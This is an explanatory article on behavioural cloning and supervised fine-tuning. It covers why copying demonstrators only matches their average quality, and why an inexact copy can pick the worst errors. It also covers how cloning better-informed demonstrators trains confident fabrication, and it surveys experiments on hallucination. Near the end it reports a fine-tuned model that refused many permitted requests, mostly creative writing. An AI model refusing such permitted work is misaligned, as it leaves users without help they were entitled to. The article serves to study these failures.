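# The limits of behavioural cloning: demonstration quality, inherited errors and the missing notion of "better"

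## What behavioural cloning is and what it optimises

Behavioural cloning trains a model to act by having it copy recorded behaviour. Someone performs a task, a program records what they did in each situation, and the model learns to produce the same action in the same situation. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that transfer a skill from an expert to a learner through examples. Its early uses were in vehicles and robots, but it is now used most in language models, where it is called supervised fine-tuning.

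Much of the appeal of behavioural cloning is that it needs no description of the goal. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that people often find a task easier to demonstrate than to program or to express as a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour). But a model that copies its demonstrations exactly only matches their average. The model also inherits annotators' inconsistencies and biases, and nothing in the training marks one response as better than another. These limits have conditions and exceptions, but all of them arise from the quantity that training minimises.

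Behavioural cloning fits a policy to demonstrations by supervised learning, with no reward in the objective. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation or, for a language model, of each response to a prompt. A *demonstration* is a recorded action or response that the model is trained to reproduce. The person or model that produced it is the demonstrator, or the annotator if it is a person a company hired to write or label data. Gammelli and colleagues reduce the procedure to four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss function that measures the gap between the policy's actions and the demonstrated ones, and adjust the policy's parameters to minimise that loss.

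### From steering to writing

The classic early case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. This version was not yet behavioural cloning in the strict sense, because the steering directions it learned from did not come from a driver.

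The 1991 version, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, did learn from a person as they drove the van. The network's input was the current camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and its target was the driver's current steering direction. Thirty output units represented directions from sharp left to sharp right. The target was encoded as a smooth hill of activation over these units, which Pomerleau interpreted as a probability density for the correct direction. After about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never encountered.

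Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same recipe to a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The situation is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the colour of the sky. The written answer becomes a series of small demonstrations. Given the question, the model should write "The"; given the question and "The", it should write "color"; and so on. A paragraph of 200 tokens therefore supplies 200 situations with one correct action each, much as a few minutes of driving supplied many training examples for ALVINN.

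*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) once used millions of tokens and now uses up to hundreds of billions, with answers that often come from other models. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, usually follows. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both stages for a current open-weight model. Imitation can achieve a lot by itself, though, so the limits of cloning don't come from the method being weak. Hassid and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model from random initial weights on SFT data alone, with no pretraining, and it scored 51% on a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

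### The cross-entropy loss

Suppose the training set holds N demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt xᵢ and a response yᵢ. The *cross-entropy loss* is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π is the policy being trained, and π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability it gives to response yᵢ after prompt xᵢ. Σᵢ sums over the demonstrations, and 1/N turns the sum into an average. With the logarithm and the minus sign, the loss for a demonstrated response is 0 when the policy gives it probability 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

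Since a language model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives an equivalent reading of this sum. At every position the target is a distribution with probability 1 on the demonstrator's token and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. At that position, then, probability that the model spends on a perfectly good synonym costs exactly as much as probability that it spends on gibberish.

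### Why this means copying a distribution

When two demonstrators answer the same prompt differently, their all-or-nothing targets conflict. A short piece of algebra shows how training handles the conflict.

Let p(y | x) be the demonstrators' distribution, meaning the probability that a demonstration for prompt x consists of response y. With many demonstrations, the loss on that prompt becomes

L(π) = −Σᵧ p(y | x) log π(y | x)

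where the sum now runs over all possible responses. For any single response, −log π equals −log p + log(p/π), because the two log p terms cancel. Putting this into the sum splits the loss in two:

L(π) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

H(p) = −Σᵧ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

KL(p ‖ π) = Σᵧ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / π(y | x)]

H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrators' distribution, which measures how varied their responses are. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The other term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimising the cross-entropy loss is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states this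 result as a formal proposition. The best achievable policy gives each response with the same probability as the demonstrators did. If there are several demonstrators, p is the mixture of their distributions, and the best policy reproduces that mixture.

Reaching that optimum takes unlimited demonstrations and a model flexible enough to represent p. A less flexible model can only get as close to p as its form allows. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this by calling SFT a projection of the teacher's distribution onto the model family. Real datasets also tend to contain one response per prompt, so a model has to learn how often different responses occur from similar prompts.

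Suppose 80% of demonstrators describe a particular sky as "blue" and 20% as "grey". The table compares three policies, using natural logarithms.

| Policy (blue / grey) | Loss | KL(p ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The loss cannot go below 0.50, the entropy of the demonstrators' own answers. A policy that nearly always gives the majority answer has a higher loss than a coin flip because the loss depends on the "forward" divergence, KL(p ‖ π). This weights every response by how often the demonstrators gave it, so the loss rises sharply if a policy gives very little probability to something they did one time in five. Researchers call the result mass-covering because the model spreads its probability over everything in the demonstrations. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ p), in the last column,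 ranks the two imperfect policies the other way round.

Reverse KL might suit someone who wants a more decisive copy, but it is harder to compute than forward KL, which needs only the recorded responses. Sun and van der Schaar point out that reverse KL requires the probability that the demonstrator would have given to each response the model generates, which nobody knows. The usual way around this is to train a second network to tell the model's responses from the demonstrators', which has a reputation for being unstable and needing a lot of compute.

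Users may also see a different distribution from the one the model copied. *Temperature* is a sampling setting, T, that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, a perfect copy calls the sky blue 80% of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure rises to 94%, and as T approaches 0 it approaches 100%. Language models apply the setting token by token. Temperatures below 1 favour whatever was already most probable, whether or not it was good.

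### What the loss leaves out

The *quality* of response y to prompt x, written r(x, y), is how good the response really is. An evaluator may know r(x, y), but the loss contains only responses and probabilities. If "green" replaced "grey" in the example, a fifth of the demonstrators would be plainly wrong, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

In behavioural cloning, quality depends on who provides the demonstrations and which ones are kept. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, treat each response as a "golden answer" from an expert policy, and Gammelli and colleagues note that imitation learning assumes behaviour that is optimal or at least good. These are assumptions about the data, and the mathematics is the same whether the annotator is careful or careless. Sun and van der Schaar identify the missing reward signal as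 the characteristic difficulty of learning from demonstrations. Reward models, which score responses, are the best-known attempt to supply one.

Pomerleau met a version of this problem with ALVINN. The program kept 200 road scenes and replaced 15 at a time. Ten of the 15 were the scenes with the lowest error, which the network had already mastered. But drivers sometimes steer the wrong way for a moment, and the network could not learn those scenes properly, so removing only low-error scenes would have let the mistakes accumulate. The program chose the other five at random to clear out those mistakes. A high error could come from a difficult bend or a driver's mistake, and the error alone did not distinguish them.

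### Compounding error is a separate problem

The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning, which exists even with perfect demonstrators, is that small mistakes lead the policy into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes more mistakes. A driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back there, so Pomerleau had to shift each camera image sideways in software, making 14 extra views with corrected steering directions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the resulting damage that grows with the square of the task's length, because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong and each early error can spoil more of what follows. How far this applies to language models is less clear. Zeng and colleagues cite newer work in which the guarantees do not deteriorate on long tasks, provided that training minimises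 the cross-entropy loss exactly, which it cannot do for the policy classes that neural networks form. In the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged dataset. This fills gaps in coverage but does not correct bad answers from the expert.

### One prompt, three annotators

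The limits that come from demonstration quality need no long sequence of actions, and a single prompt is enough to show them. Suppose that the prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but padded, and C is confidently wrong. Three annotators write equal numbers of demonstrations for it, and none of them answers the same way every time. Each annotator is thus a policy too, with these probabilities:

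| | A: correct and clear | B: correct but padded | C: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality r | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Annotator 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Annotator 2 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Annotator 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Each annotator answers correctly most of the time, but the second is wrong more often than the others, and the third pads about half of their correct answers. The training set includes the text of their answers but not the quality scores, which the evaluator keeps.

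## Why an exact copy only matches its demonstrators' average

A model that exactly copies several demonstrators performs only as well as their average. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, expresses the common view that a model trained by imitation "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator", and adds that more examples from the same source won't raise this limit. This is right for one demonstrator, under conditions that a short proof makes explicit, but too generous for several.

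Verma illustrates the ceiling with a model that learned to use a search engine from thousands of expert traces. The experts searched again when the first results were thin, but the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. An exact copy would have searched again as often as the experts did in the same situation, so this model fell short of its demonstrators and doesn't really illustrate the ceiling.

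### The proof

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved the result in an idealised setting. Each prompt goes to one of k demonstrators, chosen at random with equal probability. The learner has unlimited data and can choose any policy.

Write πᵢ(y | x) for the probability that demonstrator i gives response y to prompt x. Pooling the demonstrations produces the mixture

p(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

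The cross-entropy loss is lowest only when the policy π equals p, so the exact copy is this mixture. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) uses the same fact in a proof about demonstrators of differing skill.

Language models write one token at a time, but this doesn't change the result. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that a series of next-token distributions can represent any distribution over whole responses, because each one can depend on everything written so far. Suppose the opening words of an answer show that it is correct but padded (answer B in the three-annotator example). The chance that annotator 3 wrote it then rises from 33% to 44%, and the probabilities for the next token shift accordingly. The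 copy therefore produces each whole answer as often as the annotators do, instead of combining phrases from different answers.

The next step concerns quality. A policy's expected quality on a prompt is the quality of each response weighted by its probability:

Q(π, x) = Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y)

This is linear in the policy, which means that blending two policies half and half gives a quality exactly halfway between theirs. Putting the mixture into the formula gives

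Q(p, x) = (1/k) Σᵢ Q(πᵢ, x)

Averaging both sides over the test prompts gives the same relation between overall scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

Q(p) = (1/k) Σᵢ Q(πᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ Q(πᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, for any demonstrators and any test prompts, at least one demonstrator scores at least as high as the copy. The copy ties with the best demonstrator only if all of them are equally good. By the same argument, it never scores below the worst one.

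The equality also holds on each prompt separately, so the copy cannot combine its demonstrators' strengths. Suppose one annotator averages 0.9 on mathematics and 0.3 on law, and another does the reverse. Each averages 0.6 on an even mix of questions, and the copy averages 0.6 in both subjects. An editor who knew the two annotators would send each question to the stronger one and average 0.9.

### The three annotators

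In the running example, annotator 1's expected quality is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.62 for annotator 2 and 0.64 for annotator 3. Their pooled answers are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, so the exact copy scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68, which is the average of 0.78, 0.62 and 0.64.

The table sets the loss of several policies on the pooled demonstrations beside their quality.

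| Policy | A / B / C | Loss | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 50% / 30% / 20% | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Annotator 3 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Annotator 2 | 50% / 20% / 30% | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Annotator 1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| Nearly always A | 98% / 1% / 1% | 2.31 | 0.99 |

The copy is better than two of the three annotators, so matching the average isn't always a bad result. But annotator 1, the best of the three, has the highest loss. A model that started as a perfect imitation of annotator 1 and then trained on everyone's demonstrations would lower its loss from 1.08 to 1.03, while its quality would drop from 0.78 to 0.68.

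The same holds when annotators contribute unequally. If annotator 1 wrote half of the demonstrations and the other two wrote a quarter each, the copy would score about 0.71, the weighted average of their scores, which is still below 0.78.

### What the proof assumes

The result holds only if annotators are assigned to prompts regardless of skill, the training data covers the test prompts, sampling is at temperature 1, the model can fit the mixture exactly, and data is unlimited.

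How prompts are assigned to annotators sets the weights in the average. If each annotator's share of the demonstrations is the same for every prompt, the copy's overall score is a weighted average of the annotators' overall scores, and the bound holds. If annotators answer more often where they are strong, the weights change from prompt to prompt in the copy's favour. Zhang and colleagues noted that this might break the bound. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that, with two demonstrators, a copy can beat both in this way only if each tends to answer more often where they are the stronger of the two.

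The loss constrains the policy only on prompts that occur in training. Zhang and colleagues assume that every possible prompt has some chance of appearing in the training data, so the test prompts can come in any proportions. Real datasets never meet this assumption. In the chess games that Zhang and colleagues used, the number of possible positions grows so fast that covering them all is extremely unlikely after about move 15. From there a model has to generalise from similar positions, and the proof doesn't guarantee how well it will.

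At temperature 1, the model samples from the mixture of the annotators' policies. At any other temperature, its policy is generally not an average of theirs, so the linearity argument doesn't apply.

Abreu and colleagues tested this case with simulated experts. Each expert knew a fixed fraction of a large network of invented facts and had plausible but false beliefs about the rest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million samples of the experts' writing. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, although lower temperatures raised it well above theirs. Because all the experts in a run were equally knowledgeable, the experiment cannot show whether the model matched the average expert or the best one, but it does show that pooling experts improved accuracy little at temperature 1.

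The model must also be able to represent the mixture, a condition theorists call realisability. The demonstrators can be arbitrarily bad; Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that their analysis of cloning does not assume an optimal expert. But if the model cannot represent the mixture, it may perform well below the demonstrators even with unlimited data. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this shortfall can grow with the length of the response.

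### What more data can and cannot do

With a finite dataset the copy is only approximate. Rohatgi and colleagues bound the resulting loss of quality, for quality scores between 0 and 1, as

Q(π̂) ≥ Q(p) − D(π̂, p)

Here π̂ is the trained policy, and D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. The inequality therefore also limits the trained policy to at most D above the demonstrators' average.

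The distance shrinks as data accumulates. If training chooses among M candidate policies, one of which is the mixture, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations. A neural network has infinitely many settings, and the theory has extensions for that, but a small case shows the sizes involved. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, D is at most 0.058. A copy of the three annotators would then score between 0.62 and 0.74. With 40,000 demonstrations, the range narrows to between 0.65 and 0.71. Its centre stays at 0.68, however many more demonstrations the same three people write.

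This bound falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. Foster and colleagues show that the gap closes faster, as 1/n, if the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation. A group of annotators who disagree with one another isn't deterministic, even if each is consistent, because their pooled answers to the same prompt vary.

When data is scarce, quantity can make up for quality. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies in simulation on demonstrations from two experienced and two inexperienced operators. One task was to place a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds. About 62 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair raised the success rate as much as 40 from the experienced pair.

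However, another comparison shows that these policies were not exact copies. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the policies succeeded 57% of the time when trained on the experienced operators' data, 52% on the inexperienced operators' data, and only 47% on an even mix of the two. An exact copy of the mixed set would have a success rate midway between those of exact copies of the two groups, so it could not do worse than both.

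At some point, more of the same data stops helping. *ExpertGen* (2026) reports results for policies trained on 50 to 1,000 imperfect demonstrations of four simulated robot tasks, such as lifting a banana and opening a drawer. Performance barely changed beyond about 200 demonstrations. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because limits in a policy's network or training can also stop it from improving.

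### Average quality and the best response

The bound concerns average quality, and individual responses can be much better. Half of the copy's answers in the running example are A, with a quality of 1. If someone draws four answers from the copy and can recognise the best of them, the expected quality of their pick is 0.97, well above the 0.78 that annotator 1 averages with a single answer. (Annotator 1, given the same four attempts, would reach 0.99.)

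This procedure is known as best-of-N sampling. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that its success depends on coverage, meaning whether the model gives enough probability to high-quality responses. They measure how often a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than under that distribution. For an exact copy the two probabilities are equal, so this never happens when N is above 1. The copy therefore produces each good response as often as the demonstrators did, but selecting the good responses still requires a way to judge quality.

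The average also depends on what goes into the training set. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) agrees that supervised fine-tuning cannot go beyond its demonstrations when they are narrow or poor, but adds that the loss does not show where the data came from. Developers can apply the same loss to human-written answers, the results of a search or samples that passed a quality filter. If a company kept only annotator 1's demonstrations, an exact copy would score 0.78.

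## Why an inexact copy can fall far below its demonstrators

Only an exact or nearly exact copy is sure to match its demonstrators' average performance. A model that can't reproduce what they did must make some errors, and cross-entropy training selects the ones that keep the demonstrations most probable, which can be the most harmful errors available. Unlike compounding error, this failure can happen in a single decision.

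### The robot that learns to fail

*Against mimicry*, an essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital, gives the example of a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't work that fast, but it can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in almost exactly the way the person did. Anyone would prefer the slow success. But the person never stacked slowly, so the closest imitation is to fail every time.

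Let p be the person's distribution (95% fast, 5% failure, 0% slow) and π the robot's policy. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ p), averages over what the robot does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, about 3.00 nats. If the robot ever stacks slowly, even once in a thousand trials, the divergence is infinite, because the formula divides by the person's probability of stacking slowly, which is zero.

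Cross-entropy training minimises the forward divergence, KL(p ‖ π). Strictly, this is infinite for every policy open to the robot, because the robot never stacks fast and the person usually does. To compare the policies, suppose that the robot stacks fast by luck in 0.1% of trials, whatever its policy. Then

KL(p ‖ π) = 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.001) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / π(fail))

The first term is fixed. The second falls as the robot fails more often, and neither term includes slow stacking. Training therefore moves all the probability that the robot can place freely onto failing.

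| Fast / slow / fail | Blocks stacked | KL(p ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 0% / 99.9% | 0.1% | 6.36 | 2.98 |
| 0.1% / 94.9% / 5% | 95% | 6.51 | infinite |
| 0.1% / 99.8% / 0.1% | 99.9% | 6.71 | infinite |

The forward divergence ranks the three policies in exactly the opposite order to their usefulness.

Christiano makes the same claim for two other measures of imitation. One is the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, which is indeed highest if the robot always fails. The other is how hard it is to tell them apart, but whether the claim holds for this measure depends on the test. A judge who sees one trial and guesses who performed it can be right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly.

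The problem would disappear if the program recorded only whether the blocks ended up stacked. Slow and fast stacking would then count as the same action, and the robot could copy the person's 95% success rate. But someone has to decide to ignore speed and count collapses, which is a judgement about quality. Listing in advance which differences matter is much harder for written answers.

The three-annotator example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a weak model can't give either correct answer, A or B, a probability above 1%, but can output "I don't know", which has a quality of 0.4 and which no annotator gave. Putting probability on "I don't know" does nothing to lower the loss, so the best-fitting policy gives C, the confidently wrong answer, 98% of the time. Its expected quality is 0.02, while the worst annotator averages 0.62. Replacing C with "I don't know" would have raised the policy's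 expected quality to 0.41.

### When every demonstration is correct

The person's failures gave the robot something bad to copy, but an inexact copy can do badly even when the demonstrators make no mistakes. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for questions with many correct answers.

In one of their constructions, with numbers filled in, a question has 200 possible answers: y\* (which the demonstrator always gives), 99 answers of type a, and 100 of type b. Only y\* and the b's are correct. The learner doesn't know this and considers two possible rules: either y\* and the a's are correct, or y\* and the b's are. For each rule it has one candidate policy, which gives equal probability to every answer the rule accepts.

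The policy for the wrong rule spreads its probability over 100 answers, so it gives y\* a probability of 1/100. The policy for the right rule spreads its probability over 101 answers, so it gives y\* a probability of 1/101. Maximum likelihood (equivalently, minimising cross-entropy) therefore selects the wrong rule, whose policy answers correctly 1% of the time, over the right rule, whose policy is always correct. More data strengthens this preference. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood favours the wrong rule by about 21,000 to 1.

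Adding the policy "always answer y\*" to the candidates would solve this, since the learner could then copy the demonstrator exactly. But a more flexible set of policies can fail in another way. In a second construction, 0 is the only correct answer to every question, but the learner also considers it possible that 0 and 1 are both correct. A policy that answers 0 to every question in the training set and 1 to every other question fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the training set covers 1% of the questions, this policy is right 1% of the time. Neural networks usually generalise better than this worst case, but a policy that generalises and one that doesn't can give the training data the same likelihood.

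The usual guarantees for cloning assume that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Joshi and colleagues propose a learner whose guarantee assumes only that the true rule for scoring answers is on a known, finite list. The demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way.

In the simplest version, every rule on the list starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer whose accepting rules have the highest total weight. It then sees a correct demonstration, but doesn't find out whether its own answer was right. It discards every rule that rejects the demonstration, doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

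The total weight never rises, because the rules that accept the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those that accept the demonstration. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. After M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the starting number of rules, so with a million rules the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. In the 200-answer example, both rules accept y\*, so the learner gives that answer from the first question.

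A version of this learner, trained on a fixed set of m perfect demonstrations with a list of R rules, has an average quality within (16 ln R + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million rules, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.027. If the demonstrators are imperfect, the guarantee is relative to their average quality, and the gap may shrink only as 1/√m.

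The drawback is computation, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem. Rohatgi and colleagues find a related obstacle for long responses. When the model can't represent its demonstrators, a better learning method could in principle stop the errors from growing with length, but any efficient algorithm can improve on ordinary next-token training only to a limited extent.

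### Cloning a demonstrator who knows more

Fast stacking was beyond the robot's reach, but a language model can write any text. However, it may not know which text is true. Leo Gao described the consequence in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*.

Suppose the demonstrators always state the birth years of little-known people correctly, but the model can only narrow each person's birth year to ten equally likely candidates. The policy with the lowest expected loss gives each year 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. A policy that output "I don't know" half the time would have only 5% left for each year, and its loss would be ln 20, or 3.00. Training therefore pushes the model to name a year every time, with the same confidence as the demonstrators, even though it is wrong in 90% of cases.

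Gao gives the general form. If h stands for what the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't, the model's best imitation is

P(y) = Σₕ P(y | h) P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of h and acting as though the model had observed it. Nothing in the output marks the guess, so the fault is hard to notice. The same reasoning applies to behaviour other than stating facts, such as asking for clarification. A well-informed demonstrator seldom needs to ask, so a less informed model will also seldom ask. If the model knows more than the demonstrator, it makes the opposite error and asks for information it doesn't need.

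### Style without substance

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) is the best-known early test of copying a more capable system. Many developers were then fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

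About 70 crowdworkers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Tests with known answers gave different results. The table shows scores on one of these tests, a set of factual questions called Natural Questions.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
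|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training the models to imitate its conversations moved their scores further from ChatGPT's, although their style became very similar. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT, answering a second time, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitation model. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but nearly everything it wrote was wrong.

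Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because conversational training data was a poor match for the benchmarks, so the lower scores don't prove that imitation taught the models to make things up. In the last row of the table, training on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs was enough to raise the scores, so imitation worked when the demonstrations resembled the test.

The amount of data also mattered. Gudibande and colleagues argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset closer in size to a pretraining dataset. Imitation can pass on substance as well as style when it uses today's far larger fine-tuning datasets, as it did for Hassid and colleagues' programming model.

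### Do new facts teach a model to fabricate?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested more directly whether demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge do harm. They first measured how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S model answered each factual question. They prompted it with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set collected one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. They labelled a fact unknown if no answer was correct, and highly known if every answer at temperature 0 was correct. Two categories covered the cases in between.

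They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised them and its accuracy on the separate questions had dropped considerably. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

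Across all the runs, a straight line described the effect well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the fractions of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for, much as one would expect from Gao's argument.

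Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage but found a different cause. Using newer open models and an even mix of known and unknown facts, they saw accuracy on other well-known facts peak at 93% and then fall by about 15 percentage points. Next they taught a model invented places and their countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so they should have done similar harm if the cause were a habit of answering without knowledge.

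Learning a million facts about realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million facts about random codes lowered it by at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues also tried partly realistic names, using 10,000 facts, and the more the names resembled real ones, the larger the loss, which rose steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3. The new facts were overwriting similar old ones. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier snapshot's output distribution cut the original 15-point loss to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

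This changes what the 2024 result means, but it doesn't refute Gao's argument, which is about what a model does when it never learned the answer. Both experiments measured accuracy on facts the model had learned before fine-tuning. A 2026 experiment comes closer to testing Gao's argument.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used ordinary instruction data written by volunteers and crowdworkers. They split each response into claims and had another model write five questions about each claim. They counted a claim as known if the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could answer at least two of the questions correctly and contradicted the claim on no more than two. They built three training sets with the same prompts and 302 refusals, which differed only in the factual claims in the remaining 1,777 responses. The table shows how the fine-tuned models did when asked for biographies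 of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Share of claims supported by evidence | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had seen equally many refusals, but only the first refused often. This is probably because its training data was consistent, with facts where the model had the knowledge and refusals where it had too little. The other two sets also contained confident answers that the model lacked the knowledge to support, and the models trained on them answered confidently too. This is good evidence for Gao's mechanism, although it comes from one base model and one dataset, and response lengths differed between the three sets. The harm also wasn't proportional to the share of unknown claims, since the models trained on 50% and 0% known claims made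 errors at almost the same rate.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses given to unknown examples in its training data. That suggests changing the demonstrations. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model's wrong answers after 50 passes fell from 61% to 21% of all test questions, and its correct answers fell from 39% to 34%.

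Becker and colleagues' method has a similar drawback. Their main model, trained on responses stripped of unknown claims, refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies and produced about half as many supported claims as a model trained on the original responses. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

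## How disagreement between annotators passes into the model

Two competent annotators often answer the same prompt differently, and one annotator may answer it differently on different days. Such variation is called *inconsistency* when it has no common direction. Errors that most annotators make in the same direction are shared biases, which pooling answers doesn't cancel. A model trained on inconsistent answers reproduces their spread if it outputs probabilities, but may average them if it outputs a single number.

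### Reproducing the spread

The exact copy in the running example gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If someone asks it the same question twice, the chance of getting two different answers is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 62%.

A cloned model can give different answers to the same question even if each annotator is perfectly consistent. If annotator 1 always gave A, annotator 2 always gave B and annotator 3 always gave C, a model that copied all three equally would change its answer to a repeated question two times in three. A low sampling temperature can reduce this variation.

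### Averaging incompatible actions

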